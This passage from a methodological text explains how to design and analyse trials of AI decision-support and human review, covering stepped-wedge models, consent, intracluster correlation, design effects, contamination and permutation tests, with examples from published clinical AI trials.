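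The usual analysis avoids this by giving each site its own baseline and each period its own level. If $Y_{jt}$ is the average outcome at site $j$ in period $t$, and $X_{jt}$ is 1 once the site has switched and 0 before, the model is

$$Y_{jt} = \alpha_j + \beta_t + \theta X_{jt} + \text{error}.$$

$\alpha_j$ stands for lasting differences between sites, $\beta_t$ for changes over time that all sites share, and $\theta$ for the effect of the treatment. With two offices, the estimate of $\theta$ is the gap between them in month 2, when only A has switched, minus the average gap in months 1 and 3, when both are in the same arm. In the example all three gaps are zero, so the estimate is zero, which is correct.

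The model assumes that the treatment has its full effect immediately and that the effect stays constant. Suppose there is no trend over time, but reviewers need practice, so own-decision-first review removes one point of error in its first month and two in its second.

| Error rate | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office A (switches in month 2) | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| Office B (switches in month 3) | 10% | 10% | 9% |
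| Gap, A minus B | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The estimate is $-1 - (0 - 1)/2 = -0.5$, a gain of half a point, which is less than the gain in either month. In month 3 office A is ahead because it has had more practice, but the model counts that lead as part of a permanent difference between the offices and subtracts half of it. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the effects in the first and second month of use, the estimate is $1.5\,\theta_1 - 0.5\,\theta_2$, so the later effect counts negatively. Had the gain in the second month been four points instead of two, the estimate would have been $+0.5$, as if own-decision-first review *raised* the error rate by half a point.

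Many analysts treat the differences between sites as random draws, which makes the weights less extreme but doesn't remove the problem. *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions* (2025) derives the same kind of result for trials of several treatments, where an estimate that assumes a constant effect is an unevenly weighted average of the effects at different lengths of use.

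The remedy is to estimate a separate effect for each *exposure time*, the length of time since a site switched. Researchers can then report either the average effect over a stretch of exposure time or the effect at one point in it, as Kenny, Voldal and colleagues explain in *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies* (2025). In the example, comparing office A's improvement from month 1 to month 2 with office B's gives the first month's gain of one point. Subtracting that gain from office B's result in month 3 shows that the month was otherwise ordinary, and office A's result then gives the second month's gain of two points. *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (2021) recommends using a model that lets the effect vary unless researchers have compelling evidence that it is immediate. Researchers will seldom have such evidence in a trial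 of human review, since trust and skill take time to change.

This remedy in turn assumes that the first month of use has the same effect whenever it happens. A software update halfway through the trial would violate this assumption, because the effect would then depend on the calendar and not on how long a site had used the tool. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* (Lee, Turner and Kenny, 2024) shows that using an exposure-time model when the effect depends on the calendar, or the reverse, can even produce an estimate with the wrong sign. The constant-effect model works fairly well when effects depend on the calendar. Researchers therefore have to decide beforehand which kind of change they expect, and it helps not to update the software during the trial. A parallel trial avoids this problem because it has untreated sites to compare with at every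 date and every length of use.

### Stroke alerts at four Houston hospitals

In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a stepped wedge trial to test software that checks the brain scans of people with suspected stroke for a blocked large artery. Within about five minutes, it sends an alert to the phones of the stroke team, who decide whether to perform a thrombectomy, which removes the clot through a catheter. The researchers ruled out randomizing patients because a team unsure whether an alert was coming could lose time in an emergency.

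The trial ran from January 2021 to February 2022. All four hospitals sent their scans to the software from the start, but no team received alerts for the first four months. The researchers planned to then turn on the alerts at one hospital at a time, six weeks apart. Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the median time from arrival to the start of the procedure was 100 minutes before the alerts were turned on and 88 minutes after. In the main analysis, which adjusted for age, sex and stroke severity, the estimated reduction was 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2).

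That analysis had no term for time. When the researchers added one, the estimate was nearly unchanged at 11.3 minutes, but the interval widened to between 0.5 and 22.1 minutes. The second interval is more credible because hospitals constantly work to shorten this delay, and those efforts could have produced some of the improvement. The researchers found no trend among patients treated before the switch or among those treated after it, which supports both the estimate and the assumption of a constant effect. But with about a hundred patients in each group, they could have detected only a strong trend.

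The alerts came with an app in which the team could view the scans and message each other, so nobody can tell from this trial how much of the gain came from the algorithm. The researchers add that people may have worked faster because colleagues could see how long they took. This uncertainty doesn't matter much to a hospital deciding whether to buy the whole package.

### Different cases once the arm is known

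When a site's arm is fixed for months, the staff who decide which cases enter the trial know which arm it is. Randomizing sites balances the cases that come to them, but it doesn't balance the cases that staff then select for the trial.

The Houston trial counted only patients who had a thrombectomy, and the alerts could have changed who had one. The two groups were mostly similar, but patients treated after the switch had slightly less brain damage on their first scans. Their death rate was also far lower, at 13% against 31%. Saving eleven minutes can't plausibly explain a fall that large. The researchers say the reason isn't clear, but point to small differences in where the clots were and in bleeding after the procedure. Since the software ran at every hospital from the start, they could have compared all the patients whose scans it flagged, treated or not, before and after each switch.

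Analyzing only flagged patients is not always safe either. A Saudi-led trial called SCREEN tested a sepsis alert in 45 wards of five hospitals. According to *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*, five wards switched to visible alerts every two months, and the alert ran invisibly in the wards that had not yet switched. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* reports that, among 60,055 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with visible alerts. But the software flagged 14.6% of patients when staff could see the alerts and 17.6% when they couldn't. Perhaps the mix of patients changed over the 20 months, or perhaps staff used to the alerts began treating people before they triggered one. Either way, the flagged patients in the two arms were not the same sort of people. The same question will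 arise in a Korean trial of a program that predicts cardiac arrest, because its main analysis covers only patients above the alert threshold, according to *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*.

The safest group to analyze is one that nobody at the site can influence. The protocol of the stethoscope trial, also titled *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, set no entry criteria for patients and took outcomes from pooled health records, so clinicians could not influence the comparison by choosing whom to examine. The benefits agency could likewise count every claim from people who lived in an office's district before the draw. This keeps the comparison fair, but it dilutes the measured effect if few cases receive the treatment, as happened with the stethoscopes.

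### Few sites, late sites and shared staff

A trial with 20,000 claims from eight offices has only eight randomized units, so chance can easily make the arms unequal. If two of the offices are in big cities and have unusually hard claims, randomly assigning four offices to each arm puts both in the same arm three times in seven. The agency can pair those two and assign one to each arm, as it would with similar reviewers, but it can't pair offices on everything that matters. The Korean researchers chose four hospitals with similar emergency teams and about 850 beds each, which reduces chance differences but makes the result harder to apply to other hospitals.

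Adding sites helps more. *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) randomized 77 Chinese hospitals with 21,603 stroke patients and found fewer new strokes and other vascular events within three months where doctors had the software. Even with 77 hospitals, NeuroNews' *AI-based decision support system helps improve post-stroke vascular outcomes at three months* lists differences in care between hospitals among the study's limitations.

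The Houston trial randomized only three of its four hospitals. The researchers put the academic hospital last because its many trainees needed more time to prepare, and drew the order of the other three at random. Three hospitals have only six possible orders, so even if the software did nothing, the order drawn would give the most favourable estimate of the six about one time in six. The much smaller $p$-value in the paper (below 0.01) therefore depends on the statistical model as well as the random draw.

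Some sites may not be ready to switch when their turn comes. In a Brazilian trial of AI for reading chest X-rays, only 3 of 13 centres had completed their preparations about a year after the trial's formal start, according to *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*. If well-run centres switch on time and badly run ones switch late, the actual order is no longer random. Researchers can reduce the resulting bias by analysing each site according to its scheduled date, or by randomizing the order only among sites that are ready.

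Staff who work at more than one site can carry habits between arms. Some Houston doctors rotated between the four hospitals, so a doctor who had learned to prepare the procedure as soon as an alert arrived might have worked faster at a hospital without alerts. That would make the software look less useful than it is. The agency could keep reviewers at one office during the trial, or treat offices that share staff as one site, though this would leave it with even fewer sites.

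The Brazilian protocol defends the stepped wedge as suitable where people expect an innovation to help and would object to withholding it. But the design gives the tool to every site before anyone knows whether it works. A stepped-wedge trial of the AI stethoscope would have ended with all 205 practices using a device that did not raise detection.

### Consent when a whole site is assigned

A claimant whose office adopts a new form of review can't choose the old one, so the usual practice of asking each person for consent before randomization doesn't fit. The main guidance is *The Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct* (2012), which sets out 15 recommendations for cluster trials. An update was still forthcoming in January 2026 (Goldstein, Shaw and colleagues, 2026), so the 2012 text remains the reference.

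Under the Statement, a person is a research participant if the study's interventions or data collection may affect their interests. Researchers need each participant's consent unless an ethics committee waives it, which the committee may do if the study would not be feasible otherwise and poses no more than minimal risk. If researchers need consent but have already assigned the site, they must ask each participant as soon as they identify that person, before any study procedure. A manager can give permission for an office to take part, but can't consent on behalf of the people in it.

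Researchers apply these rules in different ways. The Houston trial had a full waiver for patients. Novak and colleagues use posters and an opt-out form. *Benzodiazepine-Free Cardiac Anesthesia for Reduction of Postoperative Delirium* reports a trial of anaesthetic policies at 20 North American heart-surgery centres. Patients in that trial got a letter saying that their hospital was comparing policies and that they could keep their records out of the study, but it did not offer a choice of policy. The Dutch sepsis researchers obtained consent for every participant.

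Asking for consent can distort the comparison, since people who agree when they know the site's arm may differ from those who refuse. *Optimizing pharmacologic treatment for neonatal opioid withdrawal syndrome (OPTimize NOW)* reports that the trial team requested a waiver partly because they expected that consent would leave them with the more stable families. This concern supports a waiver, but the trial must still meet the test of minimal risk. *Cluster‐Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* warns that a practical, real-world design doesn't by itself justify skipping consent, and that researchers should justify a waiver separately for each group of people involved.

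Reviewers are the group that researchers most often overlook. Goldstein and colleagues found that stepped-wedge trials rarely report whether health-care providers consented. Yet in a trial of human review, the treatment acts on the reviewers first. Own-decision-first review records every mistake a reviewer would have made alone, and a manager could use that record in an appraisal, so the risk to reviewers may well be greater than the risk to claimants. In *Strengthening Care for Children (SC4C), an Integrated Paediatrician–General Practitioner Model*, an Australian trial of support for family doctors, each practice signed an agreement before randomization, and each doctor then gave written consent. The benefits agency could follow the same steps and promise that managers will never see reviewers' first decisions.

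## How the unit changes statistical power

With the same 20,000 claims, the benefits office's trial has much less statistical power if it randomizes 20 reviewers than if it randomizes individual claims. Claims that share a reviewer, a day or an office tend to have similar outcomes, so a difference between the arms may only reflect which reviewers or days ended up in each.

Statisticians measure this likeness with the *intracluster correlation* (ICC), the share of the outcome's variance that lies between clusters. At an ICC of 0, two claims decided by the same reviewer are no more alike than any other two, while at an ICC of 1, each reviewer gets either every claim right or every claim wrong.

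### What a reviewer's 1,000 claims are worth

Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single claim's outcome and $\rho$ the ICC. If the outcome is either wrong or right, $\sigma^2 = p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the error rate, so an error rate of 10% gives $\sigma^2 = 0.09$. Differences between reviewers account for $\rho\sigma^2$ of this variance, and differences between one reviewer's claims account for the remaining $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$.

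Averaging over $m$ claims from one reviewer shrinks the second part by a factor of $m$. It does nothing to the first part, because all $m$ claims share it. The variance of the reviewer's average is therefore

$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{m} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

Independent claims would give $\sigma^2/m$. The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, the number by which clustering multiplies the cases a trial needs.

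Even an ICC of 0.02 can greatly reduce power. It means that reviewers' true error rates have a standard deviation of about 4.2 percentage points around an average of 10%. With 1,000 claims per reviewer, the design effect is $1 + 999 \times 0.02 = 20.98$, so a reviewer's 1,000 claims carry as much information as 48 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of claims from one reviewer would carry no more information than $1/\rho = 50$ independent claims, so the office needs more reviewers to gain much power. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point effect, it needs about 6,400 claims if it randomizes claims, but about 135 reviewers with 1,000 claims each if it randomizes reviewers.

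### Reviewers who work in both arms

When each reviewer works in one arm for a period and then in the other, the lasting differences between reviewers cancel out. What remains is the way a reviewer's own error rate drifts between periods. Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design*, split the variance accordingly into three parts: $\sigma_C^2$ between clusters, $\sigma_P^2$ between the periods of one cluster, and $\sigma_I^2$ between cases in the same period. They define two correlations from these parts. The *within-period ICC* measures how alike two cases are when they share both a reviewer and a period, and the *between-period ICC* how alike they are when they share a reviewer but not a period:

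$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_P^2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \eta = \frac{\sigma_C^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose a reviewer decides $m$ claims in each of two periods, and the office subtracts one error rate from the other. Since $\sigma_C^2$ drops out, the variance of the difference is

$$2\left(\sigma_P^2 + \frac{\sigma_I^2}{m}\right) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho - m\eta\bigr].$$

Two groups of $m$ independent claims would give a variance of $2\sigma^2/m$, so the design effect is again the part in brackets, with $m$ now the number of cases per cluster-period. If $\eta = \rho$, reviewers don't drift and the design effect is $1-\rho$, slightly below 1. A case-level trial that randomizes each reviewer's claims separately gets the same small reduction in variance. If $\eta = 0$, a reviewer's two periods are as unrelated as periods from two different reviewers, and crossing over helps only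 by doubling the number of clusters.

The result depends heavily on the gap between the two ICCs, which researchers rarely know. Arnup and colleagues planned a hypothetical trial to shorten stays in intensive care by about 10%, using registry data from Australia and New Zealand. An individually randomized trial would need 22 units, a crossover trial 27, and a trial that kept each unit in one arm 196. The two countries have only 37 units of the relevant type, too few for the last design. If the between-period ICC were 0.010 instead of the estimated 0.032, the crossover trial would need 77 units, which is also more than the two countries have.

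### What the benefits office could detect

The smallest difference that the office has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is

$$(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.08 \times 0.92}{10{,}000} \times \text{design effect}}\,.$$

Here 10,000 is the number of claims in each arm, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution. Without clustering, the square root is 0.40 percentage points and the smallest detectable difference is 1.1 points. The last row of the table is for a different trial, which spreads the same 20,000 claims over 20 offices. All differences are in percentage points.

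| What the trial randomizes | Assumed ICC | Design effect | Smallest detectable difference | Allowing for the number of clusters | Chance of detecting the true 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 claims | none | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | over 99% |
| 100 whole-office days | 0.005 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 93% |
| 20 reviewers, one arm each | 0.02 | 21.0 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 18% |
| 20 reviewers, crossing over once | 0.02 within, 0.018 between | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 91% |
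| 20 sites, one arm each | 0.01 | 11.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 29% |

The fifth column and the last column use the *t* distribution, which is wider than the normal distribution, because the office has only 20 reviewers or sites from which to estimate how much they vary.

The reviewer trial would probably miss the effect. If it found a significant difference, the estimate would greatly exaggerate the effect, because only differences of nearly four points or more reach significance in a trial this imprecise.

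Crossing over looks nearly as good as randomizing days, but that result depends on a between-period ICC of 0.018, an optimistic guess equal to 0.9 times the within-period value. Arnup and colleagues mention published suggestions of 0.8 and 0.5 times the within-period value, which would raise the smallest detectable difference from 1.6 points to 2.0 and 2.8. *Communicating benign biopsy results by telephone in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* describes a crossover trial whose researchers had no estimate of the between-period ICC and assumed it was zero in their sample-size calculation. The same assumption would raise the benefits office's smallest detectable difference to 3.8 points, and the office would probably abandon a workable design as a result.

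Switching more often raises power further. If reviewers switched every week, with 50 claims per reviewer-week and the same ICCs, the design effect would be 1.08 and the smallest detectable difference would be 1.2 points. Weekly switching would also increase carryover, because a reviewer would never be more than a few weeks from the other form of review.

In a trial that compares human review with automation, only the human arm is clustered, so the design effect applies only to that arm. Suppose 20 reviewers decide 10,000 claims and the algorithm alone decides another 10,000. With an ICC of 0.02, the human arm has a design effect of 11, and the trial can detect differences of about three percentage points.

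### Records from before the switch

The office can recover much of the power it loses by randomizing reviewers if it knows how each of them performed beforehand. Let $r$ be the correlation between a cluster's average in one period and its average in another:

$$r = \frac{m\eta}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

Adjusting the analysis for each reviewer's earlier error rate multiplies the variance by $1 - r^2$. With 1,000 audited claims per reviewer from last year and the table's two ICCs for reviewers, $r$ is 0.86. The smallest detectable difference then falls from 5.2 points to 2.7, or 2.8 after allowing for the number of reviewers. That is still more than 2 points, but the audits cost nothing extra if the office does them anyway.

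A stepped-wedge trial gains power similarly, because each site supplies data from both before and after its switch. Hemming, Taljaard and colleagues (2021), in *Contamination*, give its design effect for a trial with $t$ steps:

$$\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]\,(t+1)\,\frac{3t\,(1-r)(1+tr)}{(t^2-1)(2+tr)}.$$

Suppose 20 offices switch arms in four groups of five over five periods, with 200 claims per office in each period. With a within-period ICC of 0.01 and a between-period ICC of 0.009, the design effect is 3.7 and the trial can detect an effect of 2.2 points, compared with 3.8 points if the offices stay in one arm. This calculation assumes an immediate and constant effect, which is doubtful for human review. Allowing the effect to change with practice requires more offices.

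### How large the ICCs are

The most important assumption is the ICC for reviewers, and the office's records give a lower value than the one in the table. In last year's audits, the reviewers' error rates had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, which implies an ICC of about 0.006. With that ICC, a trial that randomizes reviewers could detect a difference of 3.0 points, or about 2 points after adjusting for the earlier error rates. If the audits are reliable, randomizing reviewers is borderline rather than hopeless.

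Data on endoscopists suggest a higher ICC. Pedersen and colleagues report how many colonoscopies each of the 13 endoscopists in Norway performed in each phase of their study, and how many of those found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. In the first phase, before the AI program, individual rates ranged from 11.6% to 46.2%. Some of that spread is due to chance, since most endoscopists had only about 100 patients. After subtracting the spread expected from chance, the ICC is 0.027 in the first phase, 0.047 in the second and 0.033 in the third, an average of 0.036.

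These values include differences between patients as well as between endoscopists, because nobody assigned patients to endoscopists at random. For example, the inexperienced endoscopists saw far more patients with inflammatory bowel disease, who had fewer polyps. In an office where software assigns claims at random, the ICC reflects only differences between reviewers, so it should be lower. The table's value of 0.02 lies between the Norwegian estimate and the one from the audits.

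The Norwegian figures also show a correlation of 0.78 between the 13 endoscopists' rates before the program and after its removal. That corresponds to a between-period ICC of about 0.04, as high as the within-period ICC, even though the phases were months apart. This similarity favours crossover designs, but 13 endoscopists are too few to establish it, and stable differences in the patients each endoscopist sees would produce the same pattern.

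For radiologists, the ICC depends greatly on which cases the researchers count. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* covers 106,093 screens. Individual radiologists referred between 0.9% and 1.5% of women for further tests, and caught between 51.5% and 75.0% of the cancers among the women they screened. If each range spans about three standard deviations, as is typical of a small group, the ICC is roughly 0.0003 for referrals among all women and 0.03 for detection among women with cancer. The second value is somewhat too high because it still includes chance variation. Even the first value matters, because a radiologist may read 10,000 screens in a trial, which would make the design effect about 4.

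Published ICCs for judges and caseworkers are hard to find. *Clustering in surgical trials* is a database of ICCs for surgeons, who are like reviewers because their patients share one person's skill and habits. For sites, Arnup and colleagues' intensive-care data give ICCs of 0.010 for deaths and 0.038 for length of stay, with between-period values of 0.007 and 0.032. An office planning a trial will usually do better to calculate an ICC from its own old decisions, if the records include who made each one. Hemming and Taljaard (2023) point out in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* that the ICC needs to be on the scale of proportions. Software for yes-or-no outcomes often reports it on a logistic scale, where it is larger.

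### Dilution against clustering

Randomizing claims avoids the design effect but exposes the trial to contamination. If a fraction $w$ of the effect is lost because habits or knowledge cross between arms, the effect to be detected shrinks from $\tau$ to $(1-w)\tau$, and the number of cases needed grows by a factor of $1/(1-w)^2$. A dilution of 30% therefore roughly doubles the cases needed, since $1/0.7^2 = 2.04$.

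Hemming and colleagues compare this factor with the design effect. A cluster trial needs fewer cases than a diluted case-level trial only if

$$w > 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{design effect}}}\,.$$

With the ICCs in the table, the threshold is 78% for randomizing reviewers, 70% for sites, and 29% for whole-office days or reviewers who cross over once. If reviewers differ as little as the audits suggest and the office adjusts for each reviewer's earlier error rate, the threshold for reviewers falls to about 41%. Torgerson (2001), in *Contamination in trials*, gave a single threshold of 30%, which is right only when the design effect is about 2, as it is for days here.

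Few trials are likely to lose as much as 78% of their effect. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination*, which covers 234 articles on trials in mental health, found that about one in eight people in the control arm typically received the active treatment. Among the most common causes was that clinicians had to treat patients in both arms, just as reviewers handle cases from both arms in a case-level trial. A dilution of one eighth requires only 31% more cases. But the review counted people who received the treatment, and such a count would miss a reviewer who had merely picked up a habit from the other arm, so dilution in human review could be larger.

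These thresholds concern the chance of detecting an effect, not the accuracy of the estimate. Suppose the office randomizes claims and 30% of the effect leaks away, so that the trial measures 1.4 points instead of 2. With 20,000 claims, the 95% confidence interval typically runs from 0.6 to 2.2, which includes the true value. With 200,000 claims, it runs from about 1.15 to 1.65 and excludes the true value. Extra claims narrow the interval but don't reduce the bias. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* also objects to treating contamination as a problem of sample size, while Torgerson writes that a larger sample can often overcome it. Torgerson is right if the office only wants to know whether own-decision-first review helps, but if it must weigh the benefit against the cost of four more reviewers, it needs an accurate estimate of the effect's size, which a larger sample won't provide.

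Randomizing days is justified at a lower level of dilution when the comparison counts bias as well as chance. At 20% dilution, a case-level trial has a bias of 0.4 points and a standard error of 0.4 points, for a typical error of 0.57 points ($\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.4^2}$). A trial that randomizes days has a standard error of 0.57 points, so it gives the better estimate when dilution exceeds 20%. Randomizing reviewers, with each staying in one arm, gives the better estimate only above about 90% dilution. Both thresholds assume that the larger unit removes the dilution completely. Randomizing reviewers may come close to that, but randomizing days does so only if habits fade overnight.

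Hemming and colleagues nevertheless favour randomizing individuals in many trials that risk contamination. They argue that contamination biases the estimate towards zero, whereas cluster trials often have biases of unknown direction, because staff who know a site's arm influence who enters the trial. They discuss a cluster trial in six Ugandan health facilities of a drug that women took themselves to prevent heavy bleeding after home births. The two groups differed markedly in size and in rates of HIV and anaemia, which suggests that different kinds of women entered each arm. Hemming and colleagues calculate that a trial randomizing women could have matched the power of the actual design even if contamination had removed about half of the effect.

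Both parts of the argument are weaker for the benefits office. Software can assign the claims, so reviewers' arms need not affect which claims enter the trial. Contamination in human review can also exaggerate the effect, as it does when reviewers rush the algorithm-first claims. Hemming and colleagues explicitly limit their analysis to treatment leaking into the control arm.

### Effects that differ between reviewers

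Randomizing claims has another drawback that the design effect doesn't account for. Own-decision-first review may help some reviewers a great deal and others not at all. If so, the average effect among these 20 reviewers differs from the average among everyone who might do the job, and estimating that broader average requires a wider margin of error.

Let $\sigma_\delta$ be the standard deviation of the effect across reviewers, $k$ the number of reviewers, $n$ the number of claims per arm, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ the error rates in the two arms. The variance of the estimated effect is approximately

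$$\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_0(1-p_0)}{n} + \frac{\sigma_\delta^2}{k}.$$

As in the trial of review against automation, the second term doesn't shrink when the office adds claims. With 20 reviewers and 20,000 claims, the smallest detectable difference is as follows.

| Standard deviation of the effect across reviewers | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.2 |
| 1 point | 1.4 |
| 2 points | 1.8 |
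| 4 points | 2.9 |

The value in the first row is higher than the 1.1 points for claims in the earlier table because an analyst who wants to generalize to other reviewers has to estimate the variation between reviewers from 20 people, even if that variation turns out to be zero.

Psychotherapy researchers have the same problem when each therapist delivers both treatments. Walwyn, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Factorial Designs for Trials of Therapist‐Delivered Interventions*, propose assigning each patient at random to a combination of therapist and treatment. They test the treatment effect against its variation between therapists rather than the variation between patients. In their example with 16 therapists and 320 patients, this test has 15 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of therapists, although the variation between patients has 288. Degrees of freedom count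 the independent pieces of information behind an estimate of variation, so the number of therapists limits the trial's statistical power.

Measuring how much effects vary between people takes many cases per person. In the Norwegian study, the change in an endoscopist's detection rate between the first phase and the phase with the program ranged from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 14. These changes have a standard deviation of 6.2 points, but with so few patients per endoscopist, chance alone would produce about 6.1. The data are consistent with nearly the same effect for everyone and with effects that differ by several points. In the benefits office, with 500 claims per reviewer in each arm, chance alone would give the estimated individual effects a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so a true standard deviation of 4 would be obvious.

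The office should include the second term if it wants a result that applies beyond its present staff. An agency that plans to introduce own-decision-first review in all its offices needs such a result, so it would learn more from 40 reviewers with 500 claims each than from 20 reviewers with 1,000.

### Analysis by the unit that was randomized

An office that randomizes reviewers but analyses claims as if they were independent will often find effects that don't exist. With a design effect of 21, the true standard error is 4.6 times the one that ordinary software calculates. Even if the two forms of review were equally good, the office would find a significant difference about two times in three, instead of one time in twenty. If the office randomized days instead, with a design effect of 2, this would happen about one time in six, so it matters that the LungIMPACT researchers seem to have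 analysed X-rays as independent after randomizing days.

The mistake is common. Arnup and colleagues cite a 2015 review of cluster crossover trials in which 34% of the sample-size calculations treated observations as independent. Only 10% of the calculations and 10% of the analyses properly accounted for both the clustering and the crossover.

Leaving the ICC out of the planning does less harm when each person works in every arm. Pedersen and colleagues left it out of their sample-size calculation, but they compared endoscopists with themselves, so the lasting differences between endoscopists largely cancel. They also calculated that they needed only 688 colonoscopies per phase in each group for an 80% chance of finding a rise in the detection rate from 30% to 35%, but the standard formula for two independent groups gives about 1,370. With 688, the chance would be only about 50%. The experienced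 endoscopists performed more than 1,000 per phase and the inexperienced ones fewer than 700, so the lack of a significant lasting change in the inexperienced group is weak evidence that there was none.

The simplest correct analysis reduces each cluster to one number. If the office randomizes reviewers, it calculates 20 error rates and compares the ten in one arm with the ten in the other using a *t* test, a standard comparison of two averages. If reviewers cross over, it calculates each reviewer's difference between the arms and estimates the standard error from the variation among the 20 differences. In a crossover with equal numbers of reviewers in each order, the office should also allow for the change between periods. Missault and colleagues use the same idea for switchback trials with several units, estimating an effect for each unit and then the spread of those effects.

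This method gives every reviewer equal weight, which suits an office where everyone decides about 1,000 claims. When caseloads differ widely, the average over reviewers can differ from the average over claims, and Hemming and Taljaard advise researchers to decide beforehand which one they want. Models that analyse individual claims while allowing for clusters can estimate either average and adjust for each claim's difficulty. Hemming and Taljaard warn against dropping clustering from the model because a test finds it insignificant. With 20 reviewers and 1,000 claims each, the test would miss an ICC of 0.0005 more often than not, but that ICC gives a design effect of 1.5, and ignoring it would roughly double the rate of false positives.

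### Eight offices, or twenty reviewers

Models for individual claims usually rely on approximations that need many clusters. Hemming and Taljaard put the minimum at about 40 or 50, depending on the type of model, unless the analyst applies a *small-sample correction*. The basic correction uses a *t* distribution with two fewer degrees of freedom than there are clusters. With 20 reviewers, an estimate then has to be at least 2.10 standard errors from zero to be significant, instead of 1.96. With eight offices, it has to be at least 2.45. More elaborate corrections, such as Kenward–Roger, also adjust the standard error, but none works well in every situation. When there are few clusters, comparing one error rate per cluster is more dependable.

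A *permutation test* avoids the approximations. The agency with eight offices could calculate the difference in error rates between its two groups of four, then recalculate it for each of the 70 ways of splitting the offices into two such groups. The $p$-value is the share of splits that give a difference at least as large as the real one. If the four offices with own-decision-first review have the four lowest error rates, only the real split and its mirror image give a difference that large, so $p = 2/70$, or 0.029. With six offices there are 20 splits, and $p$ can't fall below 0.10 however large the effect. Eight clusters are therefore the minimum for a conventional parallel trial.

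The test must count only the splits that the actual randomization method could have produced, so with this few clusters, the usual advice to balance the arms conflicts with the need for a small $p$-value. If the agency puts its two big-city offices in opposite arms, 40 splits remain and the smallest possible $p$-value is 0.05. If it matches all eight offices in four pairs, only 16 splits remain and the smallest is 0.125, so the trial could never produce a significant result by this test. An office randomizing twenty reviewers in ten pairs has 1,024 possible splits, so it can pair freely. An agency with eight offices could balance only the most important characteristic, or draw at random from all splits in which the arms have reasonably close average past error rates, as long as enough splits qualify.

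Adding more claims won't give the eight-office trial enough power. With an ICC of 0.01, the agency can detect a difference as small as 6.9 points if each office handles 2,500 claims, and 6.8 points if each handles 20,000.
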